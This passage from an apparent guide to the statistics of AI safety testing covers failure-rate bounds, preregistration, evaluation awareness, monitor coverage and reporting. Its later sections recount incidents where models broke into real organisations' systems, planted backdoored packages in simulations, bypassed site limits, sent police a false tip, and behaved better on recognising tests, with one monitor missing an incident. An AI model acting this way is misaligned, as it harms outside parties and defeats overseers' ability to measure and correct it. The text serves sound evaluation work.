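Here *n* is the number of trials in the context, and *m* is larger when the contexts are more alike. With an overall rate of 0.5% and *m* = 400, the estimate for a context with 200 trials is 1.0% instead of 2.0% if there were 4 failures, and 0.33% instead of 0% if there were none. Researchers estimate *m* from the counts. If the counts vary no more than chance would produce, *m* is very large and the estimate for every context is close to the overall rate, which would be correct in the example with 20 identical contexts.

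Pooling assumes that the contexts are broadly similar, so it can hide a context where the model fails unusually often. If 19 contexts are in widely spoken languages and one is in a language the model handles poorly, there is little reason to pull the estimate for that one towards the others. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding which contexts to test again, but a low estimate can't show that an unusual context is safe.

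### Timeouts, empty answers and retries

Some trials end without a usable answer. Dropping them leaves the estimated failure rate unbiased only if the model would have failed in them as often as in the rest. That is often doubtful, because a refusal is usually short, while a harmful answer may be long enough to reach a time or length limit.

Suppose 2% of the model's answers in the tool session are harmful, half of the harmful ones time out, and the safe ones never do. Leaving out the timeouts gives a measured rate of 1.0%. Retrying until an answer arrives gives the same rate, because harmful answers are just as likely to time out on the next try. Retries can lower the measured rate even more when researchers use them to check whether a surprising failure was a glitch. If a request fails 10% of the time and researchers count a failure only when it happens twice in a row, the measured rate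 is 1%.

Zhou and colleagues, studying partly translated requests, found that the limit on answer length could affect contexts differently. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of one model's answers, and this share differed by 6.8 percentage points between the most and least affected language combinations. After they raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, only 0.8% of Gemini's answers were cut off. Gemini also returned 18 empty answers, two of them because the provider had blocked the response. Counting ten of these as "did not refuse" would have inflated two of the differences between translations, which were only about 5 points each, by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

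Missing results can also be concentrated in the most dangerous requests. Before the main test, Zhou and colleagues asked a language model whether each of 2,205 translated requests had kept its meaning. The model gave no answer for 117, of which 105 were translations of 14 chemical and biological requests. The study excluded all 14, leaving only three requests in that category.

#### Best-case and worst-case bounds

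Researchers can show how much unresolved trials matter by first counting them all as safe and then counting them all as failures. Suppose the invented study has 300 tool sessions, of which 295 are safe and 5 are unresolved. The measured failure rate is between 0% and 5/300 = 1.7%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.0% if all five were safe and 3.5% if all five were failures. The five unresolved trials therefore add more uncertainty than sampling 300 trials does.

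| Unresolved trials among 300, with no failures seen | Worst-case failure rate | Worst-case upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Comparisons between contexts are just as sensitive to unresolved trials. If chat has no failures and six tool sessions are unresolved, the p-value ranges from 1, if none of the six is a failure, to 0.031, if all six are.

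The bounds are wide because they assume nothing about the missing trials, so it is worth resolving as many as possible. A session that timed out after the model sent the fraudulent email counts as a failure. If a network error kept the request from reaching the model, the researchers can send it again, since the model's behaviour can't have caused the error. A response blocked by the provider's filter counts as safe if the study is about the whole product, but remains unresolved if it is about the model alone.

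### What to fix in advance

A preregistration is a dated public record of the plan for a study, written before the researchers have seen the results. For the invented study, it could contain these decisions:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Contexts | Plain chat, the tool session and a second run of plain chat; any others are exploratory |
| Rubric | Only full compliance is a failure; partial help is reported separately |
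| Trial | The first response to each request, in a fresh session |
| Sample size | 300 requests in each run, with no extension |
| Exclusions | Only requests that never reached the model; these are sent again |
| Unresolved trials | Reported with best-case and worst-case bounds |
| Primary comparison | Tool session against the first chat run, with an exact two-sided McNemar test that counts each family once |

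The plan also needs to name the exact version of the model. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the software checked the model's version after every answer and stopped if the version had changed. Not every provider supplies a version number, so Zhou and colleagues could report only the date of the test for Gemini and DeepSeek.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI show how registration works when things go wrong. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT by having it continue real conversations that users had started with earlier models. They registered their forecasts, hypotheses and tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, they registered new forecasts from an improved method, a day before anyone on the team saw the real rates.

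The researchers found two mistakes in their analysis, both of which had made their method look better than its rivals. Correcting them raised the p-value for beating forecasts based on OpenAI's existing safety tests from 0.006 to 0.047. That is still below 0.05, but the researchers decline to call the result confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Their main hypothesis, that the method would beat a forecast that reused the previous model's rates, was not supported (p = 0.66). Because they had registered the plan, readers can compare all three versions of the analysis.

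Chang and colleagues also registered their predictions, and several were wrong. They expected the choice of pre-training data to affect which jailbreaks work at least as much as the random seed does. The seed turned out to matter about five times as much. *IatroBench* (2026), which compares the medical help that six models give to laypeople and to physicians, registered eight hypotheses, along with the tests, the corrections for multiple testing and the equivalence bounds. It lists its departures from the plan, including a system prompt that the plan did not mention, which readers need to know about because it changes the context.

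Registration is easier to cheat with language models than with human volunteers, because researchers can run the whole experiment privately before registering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the study first, then running it on the next suitable model released. They tried 11 prompts and settings on two labelling tasks where no real effect existed. When a setting produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model about 73% of the time. A developer who needs to test one particular model can't wait for the next one, but can ask someone else to write new requests after the plan is registered.

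## What the result says about deployment, and what to report

An upper bound from a test applies to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose all 300 tool sessions in the invented study are clean, so the failure rate is at most 0.99% at 95% confidence. The researchers would get the same result even if the model always helped with a kind of harmful request that is not in any of the 30 families. Kaur points out that a model could fail only on requests that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of real use. Zero failures in a test therefore place no upper bound on the failure rate in use, unless researchers assume something about how requests in the test relate to requests in use.

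### Assumptions that link a test to real use

One possible assumption is that no kind of request is more than *c* times as common in real use as in the test. The failure rate in real use is then at most *c* times the test rate, because reweighting the test requests to match real use, as in importance sampling, multiplies the weight of each failure by at most *c*. With *c* = 10, the 0.99% bound on the test rate becomes a 9.9% bound on the rate in real use.

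Researchers could instead assume that the test matches real use except for a share *s* of requests, which belong to kinds the test lacks. In the worst case, the model fails on all of those:

upper bound in use = *s* + (1 − *s*) × upper bound in the test

If *s* is 2%, the bound is 3.0%. More trials of the same kinds cannot bring it below 2%, but adding trials of the missing kinds could.

Tests can miss severe behaviour if they leave out a kind of situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated behaviour this severe, and none of them had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no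 solution within its permitted scope. When Anthropic built a simulated test that did, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored package, in 82% of 150 runs.

That 82% comes from tests in which an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke the behaviour, so it isn't the failure rate in use either. The rate in use depends on how often a situation arises and how often the model fails in it, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise outside tests.

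*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly or only on pass–fail rates. It proposes multiplying the share of a given type of request that a model doesn't refuse by how common that type is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These types made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries in a collection of real chats, so the method gives about 11 and 69 unrefused requests per million queries. (For two other categories, the published results match the formula only if their prevalences are swapped, which changes both results by a factor of about 7.5.) The method's linking assumption is that the model refuses real requests about self-harm, for example, as often as the ones in the test. The method also counts every answer that isn't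 a refusal, even if the answer is harmless.

Researchers can check how closely test requests resemble real ones. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations, measuring similarity first by shared words and then by a language model's numerical summary of each text. Requests within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the measure, but their similarity to the user queries was only about 0.06. The two benchmarks were about as dissimilar to each other as to the user queries.

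Most people don't ask chatbots for harmful help, so any set of harmful requests will look unlike ordinary traffic. A benchmark could still be very close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to check this, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks, which seems right for claims about misuse.

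### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be lower than its rate in real use. Because the requests in a test often share a format, recognition can also be a single cause that affects every trial.

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of requests in real use, but there is a probability *a* that it recognises the whole test and refuses everything in it. The chance of a clean result is then

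P(no failures) = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

As *n* grows, the last term approaches zero and the chance of a clean result approaches *a*. A model that never fails always produces a clean result, so a clean result can shift the odds towards such a model by a factor of at most 1/*a*. The table compares a model that never fails with one that fails on 1% of requests in real use.

| Clean trials | Shift if the model can't recognise the test | Shift if *a* = 10% | Shift if *a* = 50% |
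|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 10 | 2.0 |

A model might also recognise requests one at a time. If it recognised a random 90% of the 300 requests and refused all of those, only 30 trials would be informative, and the upper bound would be 9.5%. More trials would help in this case, but researchers rarely know which trials were informative.

In 2025, Anthropic had to deal with a common cause across test scenarios, which was that the model seemed to recognise it was being tested. According to a passage Willison quotes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the company chose not to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often written that it was in a test. The set consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise the other variants as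 tests too, even when it didn't write that it had. Kaplan mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

#### How much awareness changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on how much reasoning about being tested changes a model's behaviour. One way to measure the effect is to add or remove statements about being tested in the model's written reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several such studies. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less frequent. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it raised the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5 on one benchmark. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only a limited effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning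 models.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activations to make it more or less aware that it is being evaluated. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and suppressing awareness made misaligned actions more likely in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found effects that differed between models in size and direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described a "moderate effect" on alignment-related actions, in a passage quoted by the financial site Upstox.

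These findings may be compatible, because Knecht and colleagues changed what the models wrote about being tested, and a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning models on documents about evaluation design made them score as safer, with no written sign of awareness. Developers' system cards typically report how often a judge finds written signs, so a low count is only weak reassurance. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that researchers can look for unspoken awareness in a model's activations, but this requires access to the model's internals.

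A small average effect can also matter when failures are rare. If awareness lowers the failure rate by one percentage point, a 40% rate hardly changes, but a 1% rate could be hidden completely.

Awareness of being evaluated doesn't always make a model look safer. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that presenting requests as hypothetical roughly doubled the signs of awareness in models' reasoning. With that framing, refusals turned into compliance about twice as often as the reverse.

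The same paper suggests that models recognise tests partly by their format. In a set of 5,733 prompts that varied format and context separately, Llama-3.1-8B's score for telling tests from real use fell from 0.644 to 0.491, where guessing would give 0.5. The best open model scored 0.622. Copying the format of real use may therefore reduce recognition, and researchers can also check, as Kaplan did, whether the most test-like questions give different results. Neither step can rule out recognition by a more capable model.

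### The two detection rates behind a clean result

The weight of any clean result, like that of a failed attack campaign, depends on two rates: *q*₁, how often the procedure triggers a failure in an unsafe model, and *q*₀, how often it does so in an acceptable one. Kaur measures the evidence from one clean run in bits, where each bit doubles the odds that the model is acceptable:

evidence in bits = log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)]

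In the earlier example with rates of 90% and 10%, one clean run gives log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits. With 90% and 85%, it gives only 0.58 bits.

Researchers measure *q*₁ on a positive control and *q*₀ on a model they already consider acceptable. Both estimates are uncertain. Suppose the procedure triggers a failure in 18 of 20 runs on the positive control and 2 of 20 on the acceptable model. The measured rates are 90% and 10%, but the one-sided 95% bounds are 72% (lower) for *q*₁ and 28% (upper) for *q*₀. With these cautious values, a clean run gives 1.3 bits of evidence and shifts the odds by a factor of 2.5, compared with 9 under the measured rates.

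Anthropic's September assessment simulated a simplified version of an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated site. As a positive control, the assessment included a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks. This variant attacked the site in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%.

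The test can therefore detect the behaviour in at least one model. If an unsafe model attacks in 38% of runs and an acceptable one never does, seven clean runs shift the odds towards the acceptable model by a factor of more than 20. If the unsafe model attacks in 26% of runs, the same shift takes ten clean runs. But clean runs are only evidence that the production models don't behave like that variant. A model that attacked in 2% of runs would still have a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without an attack.

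### What monitoring adds

Monitoring examines what a model does in real or internal use, so it needs no assumption about how test requests relate to real ones. Its results depend on which sessions the monitor covers and what fraction of failures it catches. If a monitor catches half of all failures and finds none in a million independent sessions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about six per million sessions.

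*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in Anthropic's monitoring the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Readers also need the number of completions to calculate an uncertainty interval for these rates. A long session can contain hundreds of completions, so the share of sessions with a failure could be much higher.

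The same summary reports destructive actions in 18% to 25% of coding tests that started from a prepared transcript. These are different events, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Such tests also put the model straight into risky situations that may be rare in deployment.

#### Finding the right denominator

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three of the break-ins. The company found them in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The break-ins involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six runs were of the same exercise and attacked the same organisation, so those four were not independent.

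The July review had missed some runs with internet access, and one of them contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Dividing the seven affected runs by 481 million gives about one in 69 million. This figure is nearly meaningless as a failure rate because the search included, by design, many transcripts from tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the model was told to attack something and had an open internet connection.

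#### What the monitor misses

Monitors need positive controls too. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

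Some failures come to light only much later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- working around a token or fee to reach data;
- using URL shorteners to get around limits on a tool.

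In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* dates the tip to 18 July and its discovery to 28 September, so a count made in August would have missed it. Such cases prove that these actions happen, but estimating their rate would also require the number of sessions in which a model had the opportunity to take them.

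Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when the company tested them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how well the tools would stop a new kind of action.

A monitor may also be switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting had disabled blocking and logging on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there. Zero flagged exchanges from these platforms would not have been evidence of safety. Developers therefore need to publish what share of their traffic the monitors cover, as well as what the monitors find. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI set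 a good example by stating how many ChatGPT responses they audited and how rare a misbehaviour the audit could detect.

### What developers publish

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. The documents gave exact counts of both failures and trials for only one yes-or-no harm rate. None reported how strongly the outcomes were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and Anthropic has since published exact counts for several incidents.

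Publishing better numbers would usually take very little work. A developer who finds no failures in AdvBench's 520 requests can report an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, assuming independence, instead of only reporting that result. Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, including the shift in odds that the developer requires and the shift that the result produced, but a shorter version is enough for many studies.

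Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), for example, describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

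| What to report | The AISI result |
|---|---|
| Event | An action beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations |
| Trial | One evaluation run |
| Context | A capture-the-flag challenge with internet access on and the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models off |
| Failures and trials | 9 of 43 |
| Rate and exact 95% interval | 20.9% (10.0% to 36.0%), if the runs are independent |
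| Grouping | Runs of one challenge can't show how the rate varies between challenges |
| Detection | Nine is the number of runs identified; any missed ones would raise the rate |
| Link to real use | None without knowing how often users set such tasks, and how often the safeguards would stop the actions |
| Claim supported | In this setup, the model takes such actions in somewhere between a tenth and about a third of runs |

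The result doesn't show that Mythos 5 fails in a fifth of all cybersecurity tasks, let alone in a fifth of ordinary sessions. It also can't show that Mythos 5 is worse than another model, which would require running the other model on the same challenge.

If all 43 runs had been clean, the one-sided upper bound would have been 6.7%. The table would then also need the two detection rates, because without them readers couldn't tell whether the challenge would have made an unsafe model fail.
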